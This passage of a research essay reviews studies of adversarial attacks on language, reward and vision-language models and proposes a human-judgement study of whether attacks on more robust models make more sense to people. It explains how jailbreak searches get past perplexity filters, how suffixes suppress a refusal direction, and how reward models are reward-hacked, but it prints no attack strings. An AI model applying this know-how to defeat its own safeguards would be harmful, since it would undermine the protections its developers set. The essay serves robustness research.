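$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}$$

A second language model, the writer, then learns to produce answers that score highly. If the score tracks people's preferences, people should like these answers. When the writer produces bad answers that still score well, researchers call this reward hacking.

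Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that expose such failures. Its reward was larger when the target reward model scored an answer higher and a second reward model scored it lower, provided that the target's score was above the average for ordinary answers. Four people who didn't know how each answer had been produced compared 50 pairs for each method. They judged the optimised answer worse in every pair for one leading reward model, and in 83 and 79 per cent of pairs for two others. One of these reward models gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

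But Bukharin and colleagues were deliberately searching for disagreement, as Golan and colleagues did with pictures. For comparison, they also trained a text generator on the reward alone, for three times the training time that gave the best results. This is closer to image synthesis, and people confirmed a failure in only 18 to 24 per cent of pairs. In the group's simulated experiments, answers made this way were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. So people often find text optimised for an ordinary reward model acceptable, even though very bad text with a high score is easy to find.

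The researchers then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks. A writing model trained on the retrained reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on the ordinary reward model. Its best answers were only slightly better, so the main benefit was that quality held up under further optimisation. The quality scores came from other AI models, not from the people who had judged the attacks.

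In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) combined four kinds of adversarial training. They started with answers people had rejected and edited each one until it outscored the preferred answer or they had made 512 edits. The table shows how often this succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of edits, with failures counted as 512.

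| Kind of edit | Ordinary reward model | Hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Swaps for words that fit the context | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

The hardened model was much harder to fool with the first two kinds of edit, but replacing words with others that fit the context still nearly always fooled it. In tests that included search systems as well as reward models, training against word swaps did not reliably protect against inserted sentences.

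Tamber and colleagues also trained writers on ordinary and hardened reward models and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers to nearly 1,800 prompts. In one setting, Gemini chose the answer from the writer trained on the hardened model in 46.3 per cent of comparisons and the other writer's answer in 42.6 per cent, with the rest tied. In another, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 per cent. The differences are modest but statistically significant. The advantage also held for the most strongly hardened reward model, although it predicted ordinary human preferences less well than the unhardened one, so ordinary accuracy can't explain all of the gain. This fits the idea that robustness improves a concept where optimisation puts pressure on it.

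A partly different explanation is that the hardened reward models kept writers closer to their starting point, which leaves less room for strange answers. The judge was also a language model, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that such judges can give high scores to the same bad answers that reward models do.

Neither study tested the closest equivalent of the image question. The editing experiment produces an attack text when a rejected answer finally outscores the preferred one. Readers could judge whether that text has become the better answer, and their judgments would show whether this happens more often with the hardened model. Tamber and colleagues counted the edits, but a higher count shows only that the attack became harder, because the text that finally outscores the preferred answer could still be nonsense.

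### Which words the gradient marks

A gradient can highlight the words that matter to a prediction, much as it may highlight the bird in a photograph and not the branches. The usual method multiplies each word's gradient by its embedding and sums the products into one importance score per word. Researchers call the highlighting plausible if it matches what people would mark, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

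Ding and Koehn (2021) used grammar to test plausibility in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because of "consultant", so a plausible highlighting gives "consultant" more weight than "parents". If the model wrongly expects a plural verb, "parents" should get more weight. They tested three kinds of language model on verb number and on the gender of pronouns, after retraining the last layer to predict only that property.

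On newspaper sentences, the plain gradients of a transformer, the design behind current language models, passed 55 per cent of the tests, while random highlighting would pass about 54 per cent. SmoothGrad, which added noise to the embeddings, passed 84 per cent. It did better than plain gradients in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Smoothing therefore appears to make gradients clearer in text, as it does in pictures. The correct word was known in advance, so these scores don't depend on researchers' impressions of a figure.

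The evidence for adversarial training is less clear. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to label film reviews and mark the passages that support the label, using passages marked by people as training examples. They measured the overlap with people's choices by an F1 score, which penalises both missed and superfluous words. On film reviews, the score was 50.6 with adversarial training and 47.7 without it. On a reading-comprehension task, it was 57.3 with adversarial training and 54.7 without it. One type of attack fooled the full system 27 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a standard classifier.

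However, the part that marked the passages had learned from human examples, so its output was not a gradient. Some of the adversarial examples also partly revealed which passages to mark, because the researchers changed only words outside them. The other half of the adversarial training altered embeddings and did not reveal this. Leaving out only that half lowered the scores by 2.5 and 1.8 points. This is better evidence that robustness itself helps, though the effect is small.

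Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, examined several kinds of importance scores, including ones computed from gradients. They combined a penalty on gradient length with adversarial training on embeddings, and trained the model's attention to follow its importance scores. The words with high scores then had more influence on the classifier's answer. This shows that the scores became more faithful, as Shah and colleagues found with images, but not that they match people's judgments better, since a classifier can rely on the wrong words and still have perfectly faithful scores.

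A proper test would compare the gradients of an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one with passages that people marked, without training either one on those passages. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) presents a method that does train on such passages and makes the model's highlighting more plausible. But FAR.AI's warning about training a model to look human-like applies to this method.

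### Training text models for aligned gradients

Gabrielli and colleagues adapted the method of Ganz and colleagues to text in two experiments. In the first, they trained a small classifier on top of DistilBERT, a compact language model whose weights they left unchanged. The classifier sorted product reviews into twelve classes, defined by language and star rating. The training objective favoured gradients for a class that pointed from the current review's internal representation towards that of a random review in the class. Under one standard attack, this classifier labelled 48.1 per cent of reviews correctly, while an ordinary one managed 36.5 per cent. Across five attack settings, the gain was between 12 and 17 percentage points.

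This result extends the link between aligned gradients and robustness from images to a text classifier. But the gradients are directions among DistilBERT's internal numbers, and a person can't look at one and recognise a five-star review in French. They are aligned with the data, but not perceptually. The attacks also came from image research and changed numbers rather than words, so the gain in robustness may not carry over to attacks that edit the review.

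The second experiment used small three-layer language models and simple children's stories. The researchers trained each model to predict the next token and to produce gradients useful for recovering the tokens it had read. They tried six versions of this training. They then searched for a nonsense opening that would make the original continuation of a story more likely than the real opening did.

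The search succeeded on 95.9 per cent of stories with an ordinary model and on 82.8 to 89.3 per cent with five of the six versions. With the sixth it succeeded on only 0.8 per cent, and retraining that version gave the same result. Gabrielli and colleagues say that this needs deeper investigation. Gradient masking could explain it, because the search relied on gradients that the training had reshaped. A search that doesn't use gradients would help to show whether it does.

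They also measured whether the successful attack texts had become more natural. Under a separate language model, the real openings had an average perplexity of about 44, while the attack texts averaged about 17,300 with the ordinary model and between 8,300 and 12,300 with the six trained versions. The attack texts became less strange but remained gibberish. The version whose attack texts had the lowest perplexity was easier to attack than four of the other five, so among the trained versions more robustness did not mean more natural attacks.

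Relevance hardly improved. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between the attack text and the real opening was 0.13 for the ordinary model and 0.11 to 0.18 for the others. No readers judged the texts. The models were also far smaller than the ones people use, so larger models could behave differently.

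## Whether attacks on more robust language models make more sense to people

If the pattern seen with images carries over to text, making a language model more robust should change which jailbreaks (inputs that get it to do something its developers trained it to refuse) still work. A string of unrelated word fragments may be enough to jailbreak a weakly defended model. Such strings should stop working on a more robust one, and readers should find it easier to see why the remaining attacks succeed. The strongest form of the prediction is that a very robust model will grant only those harmful requests that a reasonable person might also have granted, for example because the writer gives a believable false reason for asking. This is a prediction about the model's judgement, so showing that the attacks are fluent or use related vocabulary would not be enough to confirm it.

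A clean test would be to train versions of one base model to different levels of robustness, then attack each version with the same method and effort. A limited literature search found no such study. The available evidence comes from studies with other aims, most of which compare models that differ in several ways at once.

The usual definition of success also makes the strongest form of this effect hard to observe. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an altered request that keeps its malicious intent and gets an answer. A second language model, the judge, is used to decide whether the answer is harmful. If an attack turned a dangerous request into a harmless question on the same subject, a reader would agree that the model should answer it. This is the text equivalent of altering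 a picture until people also see a cat. Image researchers generally count that as a successful attack, but the jailbreak would count as a failure because the answer is harmless. Collections of successful jailbreaks therefore leave out the texts on which model and reader agree most clearly, and keep at best the requests whose harm a reader might miss.

### What makes a language model robust

Developers can make a language model more robust in several ways. They can train it on attack texts paired with the right responses, which is the closest equivalent of adversarial training on images. They can also alter the embeddings of the words, or the model's activations at deeper layers, and train it to respond correctly anyway. These last two methods allow small, continuous changes, but many of the changes don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

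Training a language model to resist changes to its embeddings may not protect it against changes to its input text. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) compared adversarial training methods on BERT. Training on attacked text protected best against text attacks, as one would expect, since the training and test attacks were similar. Training on altered embeddings protected least, yet it produced more "focused" neurons than ordinary BERT has, by the paper's own measure. A model's neurons can evidently become more focused without the model becoming much harder to attack through text.

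*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) trained classifiers on attacked text and also rewarded them for relying on the same important words before and after an attack. The added reward made them more robust to six kinds of attack. This is closer to what the prediction requires, because if a classifier keeps relying on the words that carry the meaning, an attacker has to change those words, and a reader is more likely to notice.

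Other defences don't change the model's weights. A company can add standing safety instructions, screen incoming text, check answers before the user sees them, or monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. A robustness score for a finished product may reflect all of these defences, but only changes to the weights can alter the model's concepts.

### How a filter makes attacks fluent

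The filter that Boreiko and colleagues built shows how misleading such a score can be. They counted how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of books, websites, code and other text. For any run of eight tokens, they then calculated

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Here $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ is how often token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$, as a fraction of all occurrences of $w_{n-1}$, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The result is a simple form of perplexity that is high when the text contains rare pairs. The filter rejects text that scores 38,276 or more. This threshold lets through 99.9 per cent of ordinary text.

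Boreiko and colleagues tested five attack methods on ten models. Two of the methods search for effective tokens without regard to fluency, and the filter blocked almost everything they produced. The researchers then restricted both searches to text that would pass the filter. The stronger method's average success rate on harmful requests fell from 89 per cent without the filter to 82 per cent with it, and its attack texts used much more common pairs of tokens.

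The language models were the same in both tests, so their concepts cannot have changed. Suppose 100 texts would jailbreak a model, 90 of them gibberish and 10 fluent. A filter that removes all the gibberish cuts the number of working attacks by 90 per cent and leaves only fluent ones. The system is then more robust and the attacks on it are more readable, as predicted, although the model itself would respond to all 100 texts as before.

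Passing the filter is also only weak evidence that text is fluent. A phrase such as "at the end of the same as one of the" contains only common word pairs but means nothing. The filter also rejected many requests that are clear to people who speak the language. It rejected only one in 300 requests in English, but 68.7 per cent of the same requests in Finnish and 60.3 per cent in Hungarian. Boreiko and colleagues explain that their text collection is officially English-only and that the filter works less well for languages with complex word forms.

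A defence can also make an attack need more computing without removing the weakness it exploits. On 50 requests to Llama2-7b, a chat model from Meta, the stronger search succeeded 90 per cent of the time with no filter and 62 per cent with the token-pair filter. With a filter based on the model's own perplexity, it also succeeded 62 per cent of the time but needed about four and a half times as much computing as with the token-pair filter. An attacker with limited computing might have given up, and the model would have looked more robust. A fair comparison therefore has to hold effort fixed and, ideally, show how success grows with effort.

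### Methods that write fluent text on any model

The attack method can create the same illusion. The other three methods that Boreiko and colleagues tested are designed to produce fluent text. Their output is fairly fluent whether or not the target is robust, and the filter had little effect on them. If researchers used a token search on an ordinary model and one of these methods on a hardened one, the attacks on the hardened model would read better just because of the method. People who test models by hand also tend to write text that makes sense to them, while automated searches often find unnatural text that human testers miss.

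The style of an attack text depends partly on the search that produced it. Boreiko and colleagues compared two token searches on Llama2-7b that had to pass the same filter. When they traced the token pairs in successful attacks to their likely sources, one search had used far more pairs typical of Reddit than the other. The choice of search also matters for images, since Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution search produced recognisable pictures from ordinary image models.

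The prediction can still be tested with attack methods that produce fluent text. If researchers ran the same method against every version of a model, fluency would stay roughly constant, and readers could judge whether the requests had become more reasonable. But perplexity couldn't measure the outcome, because the method would already have fixed it.

### The nearest comparison between two models

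Boreiko and colleagues also compared attacks on Llama2-7b and the newer Llama3.1-8b, using their stronger search without any filter. This comparison comes closest to testing the prediction on text. The successful attacks on Llama2-7b relied heavily on token pairs that never occurred in the trillion-token collection, while those on Llama3.1-8b used more common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the newer model's developers may have included adversarial training that made it more robust to gibberish.

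That fits the prediction, but the newer model was not more robust overall. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each token search succeeded.

| Search | Filter | Llama2-7b | Llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by gradients | none | 36 | 10 |
| Guided by gradients | token pairs | 24 | 7 |
| Stronger search, without gradients | none | 82 | 97 |
| Stronger search, without gradients | token pairs | 63 | 96 |

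The newer model resisted the gradient-guided search better than the older model did, but it resisted the stronger search less well. The stronger search produced the more natural attack texts, so taken at face value, the comparison links more natural attacks with less robustness.

Other differences could explain the result. The two models had different training data and safety training. The search may also stop sooner on an easier target, which leaves more of its starting text in place. The measurement has a problem too, because Boreiko and colleagues split all text with Llama 2's tokenizer. Llama 3.1 has a much larger vocabulary, including many longer tokens, so one of its tokens can become several Llama 2 tokens that often occur together inside an ordinary word. Even a random string of Llama 3.1 tokens could therefore look more natural by this measure. Checking random strings of tokens from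 both models would show how large this effect is.

The comparison also didn't have human readers judge the attack texts, and it used small models from 2023 and 2024, which are far less capable than those of late 2026. It shows that the same search method can produce very different attack texts on different models, but not that robustness causes the difference.

A modest gain in robustness might not make attacks more readable even if the prediction is right. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences will lead a language model to it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of twenty tokens. As an invented example, suppose that $10^{40}$ gibberish sequences and $10^{20}$ sensible ones jailbreak a model, and that training then removes all but a billionth of the gibberish. That would leave $10^{31}$ working gibberish sequences,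 a hundred billion for every sensible one, so a search with no preference for sensible text would almost certainly still return gibberish. The conjecture is untested, but something similar happened with images. Among the robust classifiers that Salvatore and colleagues examined, recognisable pictures appeared only at high robust accuracy. A test on language models may therefore need to compare models that differ greatly in robustness.

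### Unreadable text that carries meaning

The prediction treats an unreadable attack as a sign that a model's concepts differ from ours. With pictures, this is reasonable, because static that a classifier labels "dog" generally contains nothing a person would call a dog. Unreadable text can be different. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings from which language models could recover an ordinary sentence $S$:

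$$S'=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

Here $x$ is a candidate string, $M$ is one of the two small models used in the search, and $t$ is an instruction such as "translate this into natural language". The search started from the original words in random order, with some punctuation added, and chose the string $S'$ from which the models are most likely to reproduce the original.

Duan and colleagues then gave the garbled texts to other models and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of texts described invented people and things, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other came from 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table gives the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that weren't used in the search.

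| Version of the text | Invented facts (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54 | 27 |
| Garbled text found by the search | 80 | 54 |

The models kept 82.0 per cent of their normal accuracy on the first set and 61.6 per cent on the second. The shuffled version is the better comparison, though, because it shows how much a model can get from the right words in the wrong order. With shuffled text, the models kept about 55 and 30 per cent of their normal accuracy. The search added 26 or 27 percentage points in each case, a substantial effect that carried over to models of different design.

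Duan and colleagues describe the garbled texts as incomprehensible to people, but some contain a good deal that a patient reader could use. One garbled problem about sea creatures still includes the words "starfish", "seastar" and "arms" and all three numbers. Duan and colleagues say the models likewise ignore the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the relevant ones. A text that looks like noise isn't necessarily meaningless to people, so it would be interesting to test how well they answer the same questions with plenty of time.

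The models had this ability before they were trained to act as assistants. Given eight examples in ordinary language, the base versions of two models answered 38 and 42 per cent of the garbled arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 71 and 87 per cent of the originals. More capable models also seem to read garbled text better. Llama-3-70B answered 75 per cent of the garbled arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller Llama-3-8B. If this trend continues, better models could correctly process more inputs that people can't read.

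In another experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with ordinary answers. The resulting assistants did about as well as ones trained on the original instructions, winning 47 to 52 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The controls, however, are a reason to be cautious about concluding that the garbled text worked as instructions. On a test of common sense, Llama-3-8B scored 53.0 per cent after training with the original instructions and 60.4 per cent after training with no instructions at all. The answers alone may teach a model much of what such tests measure. The instructions mattered more for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8 per cent with the originals, 69.3 with the garbled versions and 55.9 with none.

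Duan and colleagues did not study jailbreaks in these experiments, but their result could apply to jailbreaks in two ways. An unreadable attack might contain a request that the model can recover, as a coded message does. In that case, the model's grasp of the subject may be quite human-like, and it fails because its refusal training doesn't cover the code. Or the text might contain no message and simply disrupt the refusal. Only the second case suggests that the model's concept of an acceptable request includes meaningless strings. A robust model could also recover a harmful request from garbled text and then refuse it, so a model can be robust and still respond to text people can't read.

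### Related to the answer, but not to the request

Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks found by gradient search are not entirely random. *Between the Bars*, a 2024 paper on such attacks, found that they lie far from a model's normal inputs, even compared with texts of very similar meaning. Simple clustering separated the attacks from normal inputs without labels. Yet the attacks were similar in meaning to the outputs they produced. The paper describes them as "bugs" that induce more general "features", meaning that strange text triggers more ordinary and understandable activity inside the model.

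Gabrielli and colleagues give examples of something similar with harmless text. In one of their searches for nonsense openings, the text that led to a phrase about the British Army included words to do with Britain, the military and divisions. These few examples prove little, but we would expect a search to pick up such words, since a language model is more likely to produce a phrase after related vocabulary.

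This kind of relevance is weak evidence of robustness because, as with the prompts that Cardoso and colleagues optimised, it appears in models that haven't been specially hardened. It also relates only to the content of the answer, not to whether the model should have given it. For example, a string of words about locks might make instructions for opening a lock more likely, but it gives a reader no reason to think that the person asking owns the door.

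Research on why attack text carries over from one request to another points to a different mechanism. An attack suffix is a short string that an attacker adds to the end of a request, and a suffix made for one request often works on others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They used a known result that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in its internal activity. This refusal direction is the difference between the average activity for harmful and for harmless requests:

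$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then measured how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

$$\text{push}=\left(a_{\text{request}}-a_{\text{request with suffix}}\right)\cdot v$$

where $a$ is the model's activity at the end of the text. Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly to begin with were also easier to attack. Changes in other directions had a smaller effect that varied between models.

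If a suffix worked because of its content about a particular subject, it should carry over best to requests on similar subjects. Ball and colleagues tested this with 990,000 combinations of suffix and request for each model. Similar requests shared suffixes slightly more often, but similarity explained at most 4.8 per cent of the variation, and almost none for one of the models. Differences between individual requests and suffixes explained far more. Whether a suffix carries over therefore seems to depend mostly on factors other than the subject of the request.

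The two findings are compatible because a suffix can contain words related to the answer it was made to produce and still work on other requests by suppressing refusal in general. A meaningless string that does this exposes a mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones, since the string doesn't make the request less harmful but does make the model's activity more like its activity for harmless requests. A reader who recognises a few words in the suffix therefore learns little about why it works.

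This also suggests how the prediction could come true. Adversarial training on internal activity could teach a model to keep refusing after such a push, much as robust training makes image classifiers respond less to changes that leave the data manifold. Attackers would then have to change what the request appears to be about or who appears to be asking. None of the four models in the study was a hardened version of another, so the study can't show whether this happens.

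In the same study, suffixes made for a Llama model that was hard to attack worked better on an easier Qwen model than suffixes made for the Qwen model worked on the Llama model. Perhaps a harder target forces the search to find something more general, as with the image changes that Elsayed and colleagues designed to fool ten networks at once. But the Qwen model was also the most vulnerable to suffixes made for its own requests, so almost any suffix may have worked on it. A suffix that works on many models can also still be nonsense to a reader, so this comparison doesn't show that attacks on more robust models make more sense to people.

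### Robust models that take pictures

Vision-language models are a useful case between image classifiers and text-only language models. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers, and a language model uses them to describe the picture or answer questions about it. An attacker can make small changes to the pixels, as with an image classifier, but choose a whole sentence as the target output. We can then check whether the altered picture shows anything related to that sentence.

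The image encoders behave like the robust classifiers. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes earlier work that adversarially trained CLIP, the standard encoder, and then generated pictures from text by adjusting pixels. Croce and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from the internal numbers of their robust CLIP models. Different random starts produced different pictures, some of them mirror images, but the content stayed the same.

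Wang, Xie and colleagues extended this to complete vision-language models in *Double Visual Defense* (2025). They trained a CLIP encoder on attacked images from the start, instead of hardening a finished one, and then trained the language model on attacked images too. They tested each model by altering photographs to make it output one of six sentences, such as a false warning that financial markets were crashing, with ten photographs per sentence. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

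| Model | All sentences, 4/255 (%) | All sentences, 16/255 (%) | Market warning, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CLIP hardened afterwards, TeCoA method | 0 | 26.7 | 40 |
| CLIP hardened afterwards, FARE method | 0 | 65.0 | 90 |
| Robust from the start, then trained at 4/255 | 0 | 20.0 | 30 |
| Robust from the start, then trained at 8/255 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues show some of the altered photographs for the market warning. The changes were easier to see when the attack was on a robust model. They also became more visible as the limit rose, though raising it made less difference with the ordinary encoder. Wang and colleagues thought the pictures made against their own two models at a limit of 16/255 contained at least partial representations of the target sentence. They describe this as a typographic attack that emerged without any instruction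 to produce letters. A typographic attack puts writing into the picture.

This is the most direct support for the prediction in any model that produces text. The attack had the same form and number of steps for every model, and the two encoders hardened afterwards both started from OpenAI's ordinary CLIP. Still, the evidence rests on the researchers' own impression of a few pictures, and people who already know the sentence are likely to find pieces of it. The attack also failed on all ten photographs for the model trained at 8/255, so any writing visible in those pictures came from failed attacks, while the prediction concerns successful ones. A better test would show the successful pictures to people who don't know the target sentence and ask them to pick it from several.

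If an attack produced clear writing in a picture, people could understand it at once, but it would also show that the model does something they wouldn't. A person who saw a photograph of a motorcycle with a market warning written across it would describe a motorcycle and perhaps mention the writing. A model that outputs only the warning is repeating the words in the picture instead of describing it. Wang and colleagues suggest training on pictures with misleading text to correct this.

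*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used image encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on very large data sets. In a similar test with three target sentences and 25 photographs, attacks at 8/255 always succeeded against the ordinary model and never succeeded against the most robust one. This is good for security, but it leaves no successful attack images from the robust model to examine. To test the prediction on such a model, researchers would have to raise the limit until some attacks succeed, and then use the same limit on the ordinary model.

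Robust-LLaVA also includes an attack in which the picture openly shows harmful words and a related scene. It succeeded on about 62 per cent of 600 harmful instructions with the ordinary encoder, and on 48 and 45 per cent with the two robust ones. The robust encoders stopped the hidden attacks completely but reduced the success rate of the open ones by only about a quarter. The two tests had different goals, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they fit a weak form of the prediction, that hardening removes the attacks people can't see and leaves mostly those they can. They fit the strong form less well, because a person who read the harmful words in the picture would have refused.

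In a further jailbreak test in the same work, Malik and colleagues paired altered images with about 1,200 prompts designed to provoke toxic language. With image changes limited to 16/255, the ordinary model gave 573 toxic answers and the most robust model gave 139. Raising the limit to 64/255 barely changed the robust model's count, which was 137. The prompts therefore probably caused most of the robust model's toxic answers, and the images may contain nothing that explains them.

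In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared such models' internal representations of each attacked picture and its original. On a scale where 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction, the similarity was about 0.53 for the ordinary encoder and about 0.95 for their robust model. So pictures that look alike to people are also represented nearly alike in the robust model. This measurement doesn't test whether pictures that the model represents alike also look alike to people, which Feather and colleagues tested with metamers.

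They also found that adding random noise to each incoming picture, a counterpart to the text filter, made the ordinary model roughly as resistant as robust ones, even when the attacker knew noise would be added. It did not protect against attackers who knew every detail of the defence. Noise leaves the model's weights unchanged, but an attack image that still works after noise is added will tend to have coarser, more visible changes. Researchers who compare defended and undefended models would again need to separate the effect of the defence from any change in the model.

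Most of the robustness in the 2026 models came from the image encoder. Adversarially training a model with an ordinary encoder made its captions much worse and left it with no resistance to strong attacks. With a robust encoder, adversarially training the language model and its connection to the encoder raised accuracy on questions about attacked pictures from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent. Attack images that made sense to people would therefore mainly be evidence about how the encoder represents pictures. They wouldn't show that the language model's concept of which requests to refuse was closer to a human one.

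## Turning the idea into a measurement and validating it

To test whether attacks on more robust language models make more sense, researchers might compare five versions of one base model: the original and four others with increasing amounts of adversarial training. They would need several training runs for each amount, because a difference seen in a single run could be due to chance. They would also need a control trained on the same extra examples without any attacks, since further training can change a model in other ways. They would then attack every version using the same search method, starting texts and amount of compute.

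### A harmless rule to break

The study doesn't need dangerous requests. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that gibberish could make language models produce specific harmless text, and that harmful text was no harder to obtain. This suggests harmless targets can expose the same weakness, at least in models of that time. But readers have nothing to judge when the target is a harmless phrase, because nobody has a reason to withhold it.

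Researchers could instead train every version to follow a simple rule. For example, a library assistant could have eight possible actions, such as waiving a late fee or extending a loan, and take each one only if the borrower gives a good reason. An attack starts from a request that the assistant turned down and alters it until the assistant takes a chosen action. Every such change counts as a success, even if the new text gives a good reason, because the prediction is about those cases.

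Many attacks will fail against hardened versions, and those that still succeed may involve the actions that are easiest to ask for. Researchers should therefore also report results for only the starting requests where the attack succeeded against every version.

They should also cut unneeded tokens from the texts. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 garbled ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an older open model. They could delete tokens from 73 per cent of the prompts without changing the output, and those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The search produced prompts of a fixed length, so some tokens were just padding. Leaving the padding in can make an attack look more mysterious to readers than it is.

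### Guessing what the attack was for

In the first task, readers see only the attack text and choose which of the eight actions it produced. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran a similar test with images in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 patterns that an ordinary classifier confidently classified as objects such as bagels and pinwheels. Given the classifier's label and a random alternative, people picked the classifier's label 74 per cent of the time. When people chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of them did better than chance.

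The second figure makes agreement look stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that a person needed only two matches in 48 to count as better than chance. Average agreement was about 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. A study of attack texts should therefore report average accuracy rather than the share of readers who beat chance.

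Dujmović and colleagues also varied the alternative labels, using ten of the patterns with four labels each. People chose the classifier's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random. When the alternatives shared the pattern's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, the classifier labelled one glowing orange curve a volcano, and the close alternatives included a lighter and a table lamp. People had evidently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, without seeing a volcano. In another experiment, agreement fell from well above chance to below it when the researchers used different patterns for the same ten labels.

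The library test should therefore include several actions that involve fees and several that involve loans, so that the word "fee" alone doesn't give away the answer. Researchers should also pick several attack texts per action at random, not for their clarity.

Readers must not know the answer beforehand. Rakotonirina and colleagues marked which tokens in their garbled prompts seemed important, and their choices were good. A typical marked token had 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for a typical unmarked token. But they had already seen the output, so this doesn't show that they could have predicted it. The closest precedent with outside readers is *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), in which people matched a model's answer to one of two prompts 62 to 74 per cent of the time. However, they read a language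 model's rewording of each attack, not the attack itself.

### Judging whether the text justifies the action

A correct guess shows that the text is relevant to the action, but not that the text gives a good reason for it. In the second task, different readers learn the library's rule, see the text and the action, and say whether the assistant should have taken that action. They should not know which version of the model the text came from, or that anyone has attacked it.

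It helps to ask readers about other qualities separately. A reader asked only whether a text "makes sense" may reject a clumsily worded request that gives a good reason. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked people whether a text looked computer-altered, which words had changed, how many grammatical errors it contained, and whether it was clear and kept its original meaning.

### The score

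For the guessing task, a simple score is

$$S=\frac{A-c}{N-c}$$

where $A$ is the readers' average accuracy, $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing and $N$ is the noise ceiling. A score of 0 means that readers learned nothing about the action from the attack texts, and 1 means that they did as well as human disagreement allows.

Reznik and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling $N$ by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer of the others. This method fails on gibberish because readers guess, so the majority answer doesn't predict individual answers. $N$ then falls towards $c$, and the formula divides by almost zero. A better way to estimate $N$ is to mix in, among the attack texts, ordinary requests that people have written to obtain the same actions, and use the answers to those.

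Suppose readers choose among eight actions, so $c$ is 12.5 per cent, and the ceiling is 90 per cent. If they identify the action in 30 per cent of attacks on the original model, its score is $17.5/77.5$, or 0.23. If they identify it in 55 per cent of attacks on the most robust version, that score is $42.5/77.5$, or 0.55. The difference, 0.32, is the evidence that robustness has an effect. The original model is needed as a control because attack texts often contain relevant words even without hardening.

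The same formula works for the second task, in which readers judge whether a text justifies the action. $A$ becomes the share of attack texts that they think justify it, $c$ is the share for the original, rejected requests, and $N$ is the share for requests that people wrote with good reasons. The strongest form of the prediction requires this second score to rise. If only the first score rises, attacks on robust models have become more relevant, but the models still accept requests that a person would reject.

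To estimate the uncertainty, Reznik and colleagues repeatedly resampled their participants and pictures at random and recalculated the results. A text study should resample the training runs as well. It can also copy their checks for careless participants, which flagged very fast answers, long runs of the same answer, wrong answers to obvious items and inconsistent answers to repeated ones. They fixed these rules in a pilot study, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the result.

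### What cheaper scores measure

Human judgements are fairly inexpensive to collect. Reznik and colleagues collected 10,080 in sessions of about 20 minutes at 12 dollars an hour, or roughly 250 dollars in wages. Garbled text takes longer to read than a picture takes to view, but the cost would still be small compared with training the models. Automatic scores are mainly useful for screening large numbers of texts or for tracking a model during training.

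| Score | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under an independent model | fluency | whether the text has anything to do with the action |
| Embedding similarity between the text and a description of the action | relevance | whether the text gives a good reason |
| Another language model's guess at the action | relevance to a model | whether people can read the text |
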